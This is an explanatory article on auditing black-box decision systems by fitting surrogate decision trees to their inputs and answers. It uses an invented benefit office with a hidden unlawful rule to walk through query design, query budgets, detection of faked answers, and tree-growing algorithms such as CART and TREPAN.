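# Auditing a black-box system by fitting a decision tree to its inputs and outputs

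## What it means to audit a system with a decision tree

An auditor can use a decision tree to study a black-box system from outside. The auditor collects inputs and the system's answers to them, uses a learning program to fit a decision tree to those pairs, and reads the tree as an account of how the system decides. The technique comes from machine learning, where it is also called surrogate modelling or model extraction. Researchers have tried it on neural networks that diagnose heart disease, a model that predicts diabetes, and a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart.

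### The system and its answers

To an outside auditor, a black box is a system whose answers the auditor can observe but whose code, weights (the numbers inside a trained model) and rules are hidden. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any model whose reasoning people cannot follow, which includes a large neural network even for an engineer who has all its weights. Fitting a decision tree works the same way in both cases, because it uses only the system's inputs and answers.

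Outside auditors usually have to work from inputs and outputs alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an unsettled dispute in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In their simulated audits, more queries and computing power improved estimates of how differently a classifier treats two groups more than access to its internals did. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs is therefore poorly placed to catch a dishonest owner, but better placed to measure what a system does when its outputs are reported honestly.

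The auditor can collect pairs of inputs and answers from queries, which are inputs the auditor chooses and sends to the system, or from logged decisions, which are records of the system's ordinary use. Guidotti and colleagues call this difference important, along with whether the auditor knows every feature the system uses, but they set both issues aside because they found too little literature on either.

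An invented benefit office must by law grant a claim exactly when the applicant's income is at most 2,000 and savings are at most 10,000. Half of applicants meet the income condition and half meet the savings condition, independently, so a quarter qualify. The office's software applies both conditions correctly, but it also refuses everyone under 25 who moved home in the past year, which has no basis in the law. Applicants under 25 make up 10% of the total and recent movers 8%, independently of each other and of income and savings, so 0.8% of applicants are in both groups. Three quarters of these would be refused anyway because they fail the income or savings condition. The remaining quarter, 0.2% of all applicants, qualify but are refused, which amounts to 200 wrongful refusals among 100,000 applicants. An outsider sees only the claims and whether each one is granted or refused.

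### From answers to a tree

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input. In the common form each question compares one feature with a threshold, for instance whether income is at most 2,000. Yes leads down one branch and no down the other, to a further question or to a leaf, an end point that holds an answer. The law of the benefit office makes a very small tree:

- Income above 2,000: refuse.
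- Income at most 2,000, savings above 10,000: refuse.
- Income at most 2,000, savings at most 10,000: grant.

Each line is an if-then rule that follows one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. Every input ends in exactly one leaf, so the rules never contradict one another and cover every case. As Guidotti and colleagues point out, a loose collection of if-then rules doesn't guarantee this, since two rules may cover the same person and give opposite answers.

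People mostly use decision trees to predict outcomes in the world, such as whether a patient will fall ill. An auditor needs a surrogate tree, which is fitted to the black box's answers instead of to the true outcomes. The qualified 23-year-old whom the office turned away is recorded as "refused", because that was the software's answer. A good surrogate therefore reproduces the system's mistakes. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) argues that a closer approximation of a model is a better interpretation of it, even when the model performs badly.

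The learning program starts with all the recorded pairs in one heap. It tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the different answers, and then repeats the search within each of the two smaller heaps. "Best separates" needs a measure, and a common one is Gini impurity. For a heap in which a share $p_k$ of the cases received answer $k$, it is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group, with the first put back before the second is drawn, received different answers from the system. It is 0 when all the answers agree. With two possible answers, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly mixed.

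Suppose the auditor has 20 answers from the benefit office, 5 grants and 15 refusals. The impurity is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. Asking whether income is at most 2,000 divides the cases into two groups of 10. The low-income group has 5 grants and 5 refusals, for an impurity of 0.5, and the other has 10 refusals, for an impurity of 0. The average weighted by size is 0.25, so the question lowers impurity by 0.125. Asking which side of the river the applicant lives on also divides the cases into two groups of 10, one with 3 grants and the other with 2. Their impurities are 0.42 and 0.32, which average 0.37, so this question lowers impurity by only 0.005. The program therefore chooses the income question. Within the low-income group, a question about savings then separates the 5 grants from the 5 refusals completely.

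### What the auditor wants to find out

Auditors use such trees to describe a system's logic, to find faults in it, or to check whether it conforms to a specification. A tree that is good enough for one of these purposes can fail at another. Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that a clinician or regulator facing a prediction model wants to know what the model computes, where it is wrong, and whether its unexpected patterns are real. That list covers description and fault-finding but not checking conformity, which requires something more from the auditor.

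Describing a system requires no view about what it should do. The tree succeeds if a person can read it and it gives the same answers as the system.

An auditor needs some idea of what would count as a fault, though it can be vague at first. Bastani and colleagues trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately left the time until the cancer returned among its inputs, which gives away the answer. They extracted ten trees from versions of the model. The invalid feature appeared in all ten and was the first question in six. That fault is easy to recognise, but others take more thought. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants at St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no information about ethnicity, yet it disadvantaged ethnic minorities and women through surnames and places of birth.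 To recognise the problem from the program's rules, a reader would have had to notice that a surname can indicate ethnicity.

A conformity check needs a specification, a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to judge an answer against. Under the benefit law, for example, a 23-year-old with an income of 1,500 and savings of 4,000 should get the money, so a refusal is a breach. Other specifications concern pairs of inputs, such as a requirement that two applicants who differ only in gender receive the same answer. In either case, only the real system's answers can breach the specification, so if a leaf of the surrogate contradicts the law, the auditor still has to check how the system itself answers.

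Even with an accurate description of a system, someone still has to decide which of its features are faults, as Liu and Yang's own experiment shows. They planted a flaw in 24 of 32 stroke-prediction models, then had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit all 32 through queries alone. Its surrogates were long additive formulas rather than trees, and they matched the audited models closely, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws, but it also reported a great many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check fixed in advance. Most of these failures turned out to be real jumps in the model's predictions that were too small to count.

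### Testing a claim or discovering a behaviour

Audits also differ in the question the auditor starts from. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) distinguish audits that test one stated claim from audits that try to discover how a system behaves. They call the first kind "Bobby" audits, after the constable who walks a district checking cars against the parking rules, and the second "Sherlock" audits, after the detective.

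Their example is a flight-search website that declares that it ranks flights by price. The auditor can test this claim on any two flights in a list, since the one shown higher must not cost more. The Bobby audit sends searches and looks for a pair that violates this rule. The auditor can prove the declaration false by showing one such pair. If the audit finds none, the auditor can be certain that the declaration is true only after trying every possible search, which is rarely feasible. Otherwise, the auditor can only make a statistical statement about how rare violations must be.

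Now suppose the site says only that it ranks by "relevance", which gives the auditor no claim to test. The auditor collects many rankings, builds a surrogate from them, and studies whether price, duration, number of stops, departure time or airline accounts for the order. This is a Sherlock audit, and it could expose a site that favours a business partner. Le Merrer and colleagues mention the historical case of American Airlines' SABRE reservation system, which pushed competitors' flights onto the second page of results.

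Fitting a tree to a system's answers is Sherlock work, which they say takes more queries and more human labour than a Bobby audit and supports a weaker conclusion. A violating pair of flights is real output from the system, and anyone can run the search again. A statement about a surrogate, they write, is an assumption about the system. Discussing mainly French law, they expected surrogate-based findings to be more useful to whistleblowers than to litigants, and noted that courts had not yet settled how much weight to give them. A Bobby audit is limited too, because some requirements are hard to write as a true-or-false formula (their example is a ban on showing "shocking" videos to young children). It also finds only violations of the claim the auditor thought to test, and nobody at the benefit office would think to test a claim about people under 25 who had recently moved.

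The two kinds of audit work well together. Le Merrer and colleagues' Sherlock audit includes confirming on the real system whatever the auditor inferred from the surrogate, and by then the auditor has a definite claim to test.

A system owner who accepts a narrow test could well object to a surrogate tree, because the tree is by design a partial copy of the system. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) sets out a framework for narrow tests. Its queries are informative about a single property and disclose as little as possible about the rest of the model, to reduce the risk of someone copying it.

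### From neural networks to any black box

The method grew out of rule extraction, an effort to turn trained neural networks into rules that people could read. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik extracted rules meant for human experts in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. By the end of 1995, there were enough techniques for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review the field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

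Many early methods searched through possible rules and tested each one against the network. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that *n* yes-or-no features allow 3ⁿ rules, because each feature can appear in a rule as a yes, appear as a no, or be absent. Twenty features allow about 3.5 billion rules. To keep the search manageable, researchers limited the length of the rules or analyzed the network unit by unit, which tied their methods to particular network designs.

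Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated extracting a tree from a trained network as a learning problem. Their program, TREPAN, queries the network and grows a tree from the outputs. They observed that it could work on other opaque systems as well, because it needs only the network's outputs.

Two decades later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) made that generality the main point of *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They proposed extracting a tree as a global explanation of any black box, and introduced a new way of sampling inputs to grow it. They compared this approach with two alternatives. A developer could deploy a readable model in the first place, but it would often be less accurate. Or the developer could keep the complex model and explain its predictions one at a time, but then somebody would have to check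 every explanation. Explaining the whole system with one tree would avoid both problems.

### The assumption behind the method

This kind of audit assumes that a tree close enough to the system will show the system's faults. Bastani and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in both of their 2017 papers, and it remains standard. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) assumes that a surrogate very similar to the black box can be interpreted in its place. *ReasonX* (2026), on logical reasoning over decision trees, is more cautious and treats high fidelity, meaning close agreement between tree and system, as an assumption needed before conclusions about the tree can apply to the black box. Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn more broadly, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that explanations produced after the fact can be misleading, unstable or open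 to manipulation.

An auditor needs the weaker version of the assumption, that faults in the model's answers will show up in the tree. This depends on the tree being "sufficiently" good, and the assumption itself gives no numerical threshold for that. Bastani and colleagues also write at one point that a good tree mirrors the computation the model performs. This goes too far, because the benefit office's software could give the same answers whether it checked savings before income or looked up each case in a giant table, and no tree fitted to those answers could reveal which it does.

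Their workshop paper contains a little evidence on this. They trained ten models to predict students' grades, with gender among the inputs, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. For those seven models, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points on a 20-point scale. For the other three, the difference was 0.11 to 0.32 points. Some of that difference may have come through other features, but an auditor with only those three trees would have seen no sign of it.

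## Choosing the inputs and checking the answers

A tree can only reflect behaviour that appears in the data it was fitted to, so an auditor first chooses between sending queries to the system and using its logged decisions. Each source misses different behaviour, so an auditor who can get both has good reason to use both.

### Queries or logged decisions

Sending made-up cases to a decision-maker is an old technique. According to *Data Patching* (2026), black-box audits grew out of civil-rights studies of housing and employment, and researchers later adapted the approach to software using scripts, simulated accounts and controlled datasets. In the classic employment study, researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

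An auditor who can query the system controls every field. An auditor of the benefit office can ask about a 23-year-old with savings of exactly 10,000 who moved last month, whether or not such a person has ever applied, then change one field and ask again. But invented people may be unlike real ones. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) raises this problem with simulated accounts in research on personalised media, and recommends observing how systems respond to real users instead. If the auditor invents a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions, the answer shows only how the software treats an impossible person. A tree fitted to many such cases can end up with questions about distinctions that never arise among real applicants.

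Logged decisions cover real people in their real proportions, so they include few cases from small groups. Among 5,000 logged decisions from the benefit office, the auditor can expect about 40 applicants under 25 who recently moved, and about 10 wrongful refusals. The auditor cannot get more of these cases from the same log. If the log spans a software update, it also mixes decisions from two different systems.

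Logs may lack inputs that the system used, too. Suppose the office's records omit whether an applicant recently moved. Among qualified applicants under 25, the software refuses the 8% who moved and pays the rest. Nothing in the records separates these two groups, so a tree puts them in the same leaf and answers "grant", and the refusals look like random error. ("Tests in which the right answer was known" covers a test for missing inputs.)

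Real data channels have both kinds of gap, missing records and missing fields. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, examined the interfaces through which TikTok and Meta give researchers data under European law. They ran a simulated account on TikTok and another on Instagram around recent elections, saved everything the platforms showed, and looked for the same posts through the research interfaces. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For retrievable posts, the interfaces supplied only some of the data fields that a user's browser receives: 17% on TikTok (from an earlier count) and 42% on Instagram (counted on one post). The names of some missing fields suggest that they record content warnings or limits on a post's distribution.

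The missing posts also differed systematically from those that remained. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude 2.5%. On TikTok, 54% of political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of other posts. A tree fitted to the remaining posts would describe that filtered set rather than all posts.

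### Ways of choosing queries

The simplest way to query the system is to resend the details of past applicants. These inputs are realistic, but they leave much of the system's behaviour untested. Saha, Aggarwal and Hans (2021), in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, fitted surrogate trees to eight models and found that ordinary held-out data reached fewer than half the leaves for six of them. On German credit data, for example, it reached 72 of 149 leaves for one model. If no test case reaches a leaf, the auditor cannot check whether the system follows that leaf's rule. The same number of artificial queries, aimed at each leaf in turn, reached every leaf.

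Saha and colleagues produce such queries by fitting a distribution to real data and drawing artificial people from it. Their program counts how often each category occurs. For each numerical column, it tries five standard curves, such as the normal and the exponential, and keeps the best one if it fits well enough. It also records how columns depend on one another, such as which salaries go with which level of education. It then fills in each person column by column, choosing values that suit the earlier ones, so that it doesn't produce married teenagers if the real data contain none. The program does not model direct links between two numerical columns, such as income and savings. It also needs real data, which an outsider may not have.

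An auditor without such data can draw every feature evenly from its possible range. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) points out that this still requires a rough idea of the ranges, and at the benefit office they strongly affect how often the auditor finds a wrongful refusal. Suppose the auditor draws incomes from 0 to 20,000, savings from 0 to 100,000 and ages from 18 to 87, and makes half the applicants recent movers. Only 1% of these applicants meet both legal conditions, and one query in 2,000 reveals a wrongful refusal, a lower rate than among real applicants. If the auditor caps income at 4,000 and savings at 20,000, the rate rises to one in 80.

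Evenly drawn queries can also make a bad tree look good. With the wider ranges, a tree that predicts refusal for everybody matches the office's answers about 99% of the time. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019), which compares ways of generating queries, reports a balanced error rate alongside the ordinary one to compensate for answers that occur too rarely. If the queries form a regular grid, their number also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten values per feature make 10,000 queries for four features and 10 billion for ten.

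The auditor can also over-sample small groups. Saha and colleagues let the user set the proportions, and on one dataset this greatly changed the result. They divided the rate of favourable answers in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the other group, where a ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning sign. The ratio was 1.14 on the ordinary test data. On artificial data, it was 0.24 with equal numbers of men and women, 2.2 with two men for every woman, and 4.4 with three. Because the ratio can vary this much with the proportions, any single figure is weak evidence about the model.

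An auditor who over-samples a group also has to reweight the results. If half the queries concern recent movers under 25, the auditor sees wrongful refusals in 12.5% of answers. Counting the group at its true share of applicants brings the figure back to 0.2%.

Finally, the auditor can send pairs of queries that differ in one factor. Take the qualified 23-year-old who moved last month and was refused. The office grants the claim if the auditor either removes the move or changes the age to 40, so both facts matter. But for a qualified 40-year-old who has not moved, adding a recent move or changing the age to 23 makes no difference on its own, because the hidden rule applies only when both conditions hold. Pairs are therefore better for explaining a strange answer than for finding one. The auditor can also draw new queries while the tree grows, as "Growing the tree" explains.

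### How many queries a rare fault takes

If a share $p$ of the queries meets a wrongful refusal, the chance that $n$ independent queries meet at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The answer depends on where the auditor looks:

| People the auditor asks about | Share wrongfully refused | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
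| All applicants | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Applicants who meet both legal conditions | 0.8% | 373 |
| Applicants under 25 | 2% | 149 |
| Applicants under 25 who recently moved | 25% | 11 |

An auditor needs about 1,500 queries when drawing them at random, but only 11 when drawing them from inside the affected group. Only an auditor who already suspects that group can target it. The approach in the second row requires no suspicion, because anyone who knows the law can leave out the people the office should refuse anyway.

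One wrongful refusal is enough to prove a breach, but a decision tree needs more than one to learn the rule behind it. On average, 1,500 random queries contain three wrongful refusals, scattered among hundreds of correct ones. Even 1,500 queries may be hard to send. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta's research interface allows 1,000 in any seven days.

When the auditor wants to know only whether two groups' approval rates differ by more than a permitted amount δ, there is a way to avoid sending more queries than necessary. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, reveal one answer at a time and update

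$$\Lambda_t = \max_{|\theta_a-\theta_b|>\delta} \ell_t(\theta) \;-\; \max_{|\theta_a-\theta_b|\le\delta} \ell_t(\theta).$$

Here θ is the pair of approval rates for the two groups, and $\ell_t(\theta)$ is the logarithm of the probability of the first $t$ answers given those rates. The first term is the highest value of $\ell_t(\theta)$ among rates that break the limit, and the second is the highest value among rates that comply. The auditor stops when the difference between the terms is large enough in either direction, or when the queries run out. If the system is close to the limit, the auditor often can't reach a verdict within a realistic query budget. Seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions can reduce the number of queries needed, but did not do so reliably near the limit.

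Clever query selection also has a theoretical limit when the auditor wants a guarantee about the approval gap across all inputs, including untried ones. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the system's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling. With such a model, the answer to one query doesn't restrict the answer to any other. The result concerns worst-case guarantees about a group gap, so it is compatible with the table above, where starting from a well-founded suspicion reduces the number of queries by more than 99%.

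### When the form of the question changes the answer

Unlike the benefit office's software, a language model can give different answers depending on the wording, order and format of the request. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, language models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time, but the same models penalised some minority applicants when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

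The study used 12 applications in each field and attached 40 names that signal race and gender. Across 40,726 requests, five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four applications. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction.

The order of the candidates mattered. The first in the list gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The audit's own format therefore had an effect about as large as any demographic effect in the study. The data do not establish that it was larger, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.167 to +0.057.

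The usual test with matched candidates was uninformative in the ranking format. When four applications differed only in the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time, as the instructions allowed. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such a request was for, the models called it a bias or fairness test 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the applications also varied in quality, and only these disguised sets could reveal a preference.

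In a side experiment in the study that used reworded instructions, Black applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 lower than white applicants because an error in allocating names had given the Black applicants weaker applications. When the comparison used the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

Vohra and Ravikiran advise auditors to use several formats, to check that every group receives equally strong applications, and to plant a known bias to see whether the method finds it. Their method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. An auditor fitting a tree should also record format, wording and list position as inputs, and vary them independently of the applicants' features. Otherwise, an effect of list position may appear in the tree as an effect of the applicant's age. Some models also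 give different answers to identical requests, and the section "Measuring how faithful the tree is" covers repeated queries.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

An operator may give an auditor different answers than it gives the public. Answers can also differ for innocent reasons. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that programming interfaces and the corresponding consumer products displayed different sources. It concludes that an audit through a programming interface describes only that interface.

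In Goyal and colleagues' simulations, the early layers of a neural network were the most useful place to look for false answers. An outside auditor cannot see those layers and has to compare the answers with something else.

**Records of real decisions.** At the benefit office, the auditor could collect decision letters from claimants, send the same details as queries, and count the disagreements. If the details match exactly and the software has not changed, one disagreement shows that the two sources differ. Usually the match is imperfect, for example because the auditor has to guess a claimant's gender from a first name. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show how to allow for this. If the matching is right with probability $p$, and a share γ of the answers differs from what the public gets, the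 chance of a mismatch on any one check is

$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

In their experiment, $p$ was 94.2%. With 127 checks, an honest operator would produce about 7 mismatches on average, while an operator who gave 10% false answers would produce about 19. Using 127 of the 750 queries as checks gave a 70% chance of detection.

The guarantee is statistical and depends on independence from the operator. The records must show what the public actually receives, and the estimate of $p$ must come from an outside source such as a census. If the operator can influence that estimate, the test loses its power. A small random sample can also miss a rare discrepancy. An auditor who checks 127 letters from randomly chosen applicants has only a 22% chance of finding even one wrongful refusal.

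**Knowledge of plausible answers.** An auditor without such records may still know roughly what good answers look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor flags the system's answers as suspect if its error on those cases exceeds a threshold. They suggest setting the threshold at the error rate of the best available models for the task.

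This protects the auditor only if the operator does not know the private cases, and an honest system must be accurate enough to pass. The correct answers must also show some gap between the groups, because otherwise answers with no gap would look plausible. In experiments with up to 5,000 queries, the approval gap that an operator could hide fell to zero on an easy task, recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling. On the harder tasks, an operator could always hide some of the gap. The method would not protect an auditor of the benefit office against a concealed version of its hidden rule, because a 0.2% error rate would pass almost any workable threshold.

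*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a system without its operator learning which inputs the audit used. The auditor and the operator first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The operator records an answer to each one and commits to the list cryptographically, so that later changes are detectable. The auditor then picks a random subset and fetches those answers through private information retrieval, which lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no answers beyond the subset.

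This alone does not prove that the answers are genuine. The subset also contains $k$ check queries whose real answers the auditor knows from elsewhere, for instance from the public version of the service. If $m$ of the $N$ candidate answers are false, and each check query escapes the operator's notice with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{N}\right)^k.$$

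Hiding the queries helps because an operator must then falsify more of the list to pass, which raises $m$. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for an operator that conceals half of its approval gap. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for race in a dataset of US criminal-risk assessments, and from 20% to 36% for gender in credit-card data. In a hate-speech dataset whose smaller language group made up 8% of the candidates, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

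The protocol requires a regulator, or someone with similar authority, who can make the operator take part. The candidate set must also represent the people the system serves, because good behaviour on the set does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. The agreed set also limits an auditor growing a tree, because any new query the tree suggests must already be in it.

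## Growing the tree

Most extraction methods build on CART (classification and regression trees), a program that Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. The later methods change where the data come from, how the program picks each question, which of several trees the auditor keeps, or when the tree stops growing.

### Fitting a tree to a fixed sample

CART takes a fixed set of inputs and answers, which can be logged decisions or a batch of queries. It follows the greedy procedure from the first section, trying every feature and threshold at each node (a point in the tree that holds a question or a final answer). A branch stops growing when all its cases have the same answer, or when another question would leave one side with fewer cases than the auditor's minimum. Classical CART then prunes the tree by removing questions that add too little.

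Each question divides the cases, so deeper questions rest on fewer of them. In 5,000 logged decisions from the benefit office, about 2,500 applicants meet the income condition, and about 1,250 of those also meet the savings condition. Only 10 of the 1,250 were refused, all of them people under 25 who recently moved. Asking about recent moves separates 100 movers, including all 10 who were refused, from 1,150 applicants who were all granted the benefit. This lowers impurity by 0.00147. A question that separates a single refused applicant from the rest lowers impurity more, by 0.00158.

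If one of the refused applicants has the highest house number of the 1,250, CART will split on house number before it splits on moves. If the records contain 40 numerical fields unrelated to the decision, there is about a 47% chance that a refused applicant has the highest or lowest value in at least one of them. More data fixes this. With 100 times as many cases, the split on moves still lowers impurity by 0.00147, while separating one refused applicant from the rest lowers it by only 0.000016.

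A minimum leaf size also prevents such cuts, but it can exclude real rules. *Interpreting Random Forests* generally required each leaf in its experiments to hold at least 10% of the cases. Under that limit, no tree for the benefit office could have a leaf containing only the wrongly refused applicants, who make up 0.2% of the total.

CART also tends to favour features with many possible thresholds, because each threshold is another chance to find a large drop in impurity. CTree (conditional inference tree) corrects this by choosing the feature first and the threshold second. It tests each feature for a statistical link with the answers, picks the feature with the strongest evidence, and stops when no link is significant after correction for the number of tests. In the example, the link between recent moves and refusals would easily be significant, since all 10 refusals fall among the 100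 movers.

Other variants suit systems that output a number, such as a risk score. CART gives every case in a leaf the same number, so it needs many leaves to approximate a steady slope. GUIDE and SLIM instead fit a small linear formula in each leaf, so they can use fewer leaves. In the comparison, GUIDE and a plain linear model matched the black box most closely when the simulated effects were linear, but no method was best for every purpose. An outside auditor cannot use three of the methods (MRT, ART and inTrees) because they start from the black box's internal trees.

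A tree also fits some systems better than others. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which is mainly about recovering tree models exactly, found that surrogates match a system more closely when they are the same type of model as the system, because their boundaries have the same shape. Giving the surrogate the same training settings as the system did not seem to help. An auditor can therefore expect a tree to fit software built from thresholds well, like the benefit office's, and to need more leaves for a system whose boundaries slant or curve.

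### Querying the system at every node

TREPAN, a program by Craven and Shavlik, makes up for the shortage of data by querying the network with new inputs where the tree has too few cases. It first records the network's outputs for the original training inputs. At each node, it collects the conditions on the path to that node, generates random inputs that satisfy them, and queries the network. In the published experiments, TREPAN based each question on at least 1,000 cases, original and new combined. For the benefit office, a question about age among qualified recent movers would then be based on about 100 wrongful refusals instead of 10.

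TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. This method is simple but ignores relationships between features, so it can produce a record of a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions.

The order of growth differs from CART's as well. TREPAN always expands the node where more questions could improve fidelity most, using the score

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr).$$

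Here reach(*n*) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity(*n*) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. After the income question at the benefit office, the high-income node scores 0 because the software refuses everyone there. The low-income node scores 0.5 × 0.496 = 0.248, so TREPAN expands it next. After the savings question, only the node for qualified applicants scores above 0, at 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002. This order matters when the auditor has to keep the tree small, because TREPAN works on the largest disagreements first.

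TREPAN can also use "m of n" questions, which a case passes if it meets at least *m* of *n* listed conditions. An ordinary tree needs five questions to express "at least two of these three". TREPAN starts with the best single question and adds conditions one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. It could go from "recently moved" to "both recently moved and under 25" in a single step and isolate the office's hidden rule with one node.

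Whether TREPAN would get that far depends on its stopping rule. It makes a node a leaf once the sampled answers show, with a chosen level of confidence, that a single answer covers at least 1 − ε of the node's cases. Craven and Shavlik set ε to 0.05 and allowed a 5% chance of being wrong. At the benefit office, 99.2% of qualified applicants get the money, so with these settings TREPAN would make that group a leaf and the tree would never show the hidden rule. The auditor would have to set ε below 0.008, which takes more queries. If all the sampled answers at a node agree, ruling out a 5% minority at the same confidence takes 59 answers, while ruling out a 0.5% minority takes 598.

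Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks for four tasks, with a limit of 15 internal nodes (nodes that hold a question). They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program similar to CART:

| Task | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Conditions, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
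| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's, but a node can contain several conditions. TREPAN's trees have clearly fewer conditions only for protein-coding DNA. C4.5 also learned from the true outcomes rather than the network's answers, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the extra queries from the benefit of copying the network.

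### Sampling new inputs inside a branch

The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues uses the same idea of fresh queries at each node but takes more care over where they come from. It first fits a mixture of *K* Gaussians to the available inputs. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own centre and its own spread along each feature, and together they give the density

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}),$$

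where $\phi_j$ is the weight of cloud $j$, and $\mu_{ji}$ and $\sigma_{ji}$ are its centre and spread for feature $i$. Features vary independently within a cloud, but the mixture can still capture some of the links between them. One cloud might hold young applicants with small savings and another older applicants with large ones.

The tree starts as a single leaf. To find a question for a leaf, the program needs inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it. It reduces those conditions to one interval per feature, $s_i \le x_i \le t_i$, with infinite limits where the path sets none. It then recalculates how much of each cloud lies inside the intervals:

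$$w_j \propto \phi_j \, q_{j1} \, q_{j2} \cdots q_{jd}, \qquad q_{ji} = F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i).$$

Here $F_{ji}(z)$ is the chance that a point from cloud $j$ has a value of at most $z$ for feature $i$, so $q_{ji}$ is the chance that the feature falls within its interval. The program picks a cloud at random with the new weights $w_j$, then draws each feature from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the feature's interval. It repeats this until it has $n$ points, all of which satisfy the path conditions. An earlier method by Breiman and Shang drew points from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not satisfy the conditions. To get qualified recent movers under 25 at the benefit office, that method would discard 499 of every 500 points.

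The program next queries the black box $f$ on the $n$ points and computes a gain for every feature $i$ and threshold $t$. If $C$ stands for the conditions on the path, the gain is

$$G(i,t) = H(C) - H(C \wedge x_i \le t) - H(C \wedge x_i > t),$$

$$H(C) = \Pr[C]\,\Bigl(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Bigr).$$

$H$ is the Gini impurity multiplied by the share of inputs that reach the node. The program finds the best question for each leaf, splits the leaf where the gain is highest, labels each new leaf with the most common answer among its inputs, and repeats. It stops when the tree reaches a size that the auditor sets, or when no question would produce a gain.

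Unlike TREPAN, this algorithm can split a node even when 95% of its answers agree. At the benefit office, it would split the group of qualified applicants, where the gain is small but above zero. The number of queries per node still matters. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 for a model of diabetes risk and 200 for the pole-balancing controller. Among qualified applicants, 1,000 queries would return about eight wrongful refusals, no more than the log contained, and a split on house number, which is irrelevant, could still show the largest gain. With 10,000 queries, the question about recent moves would clearly show the largest gain.

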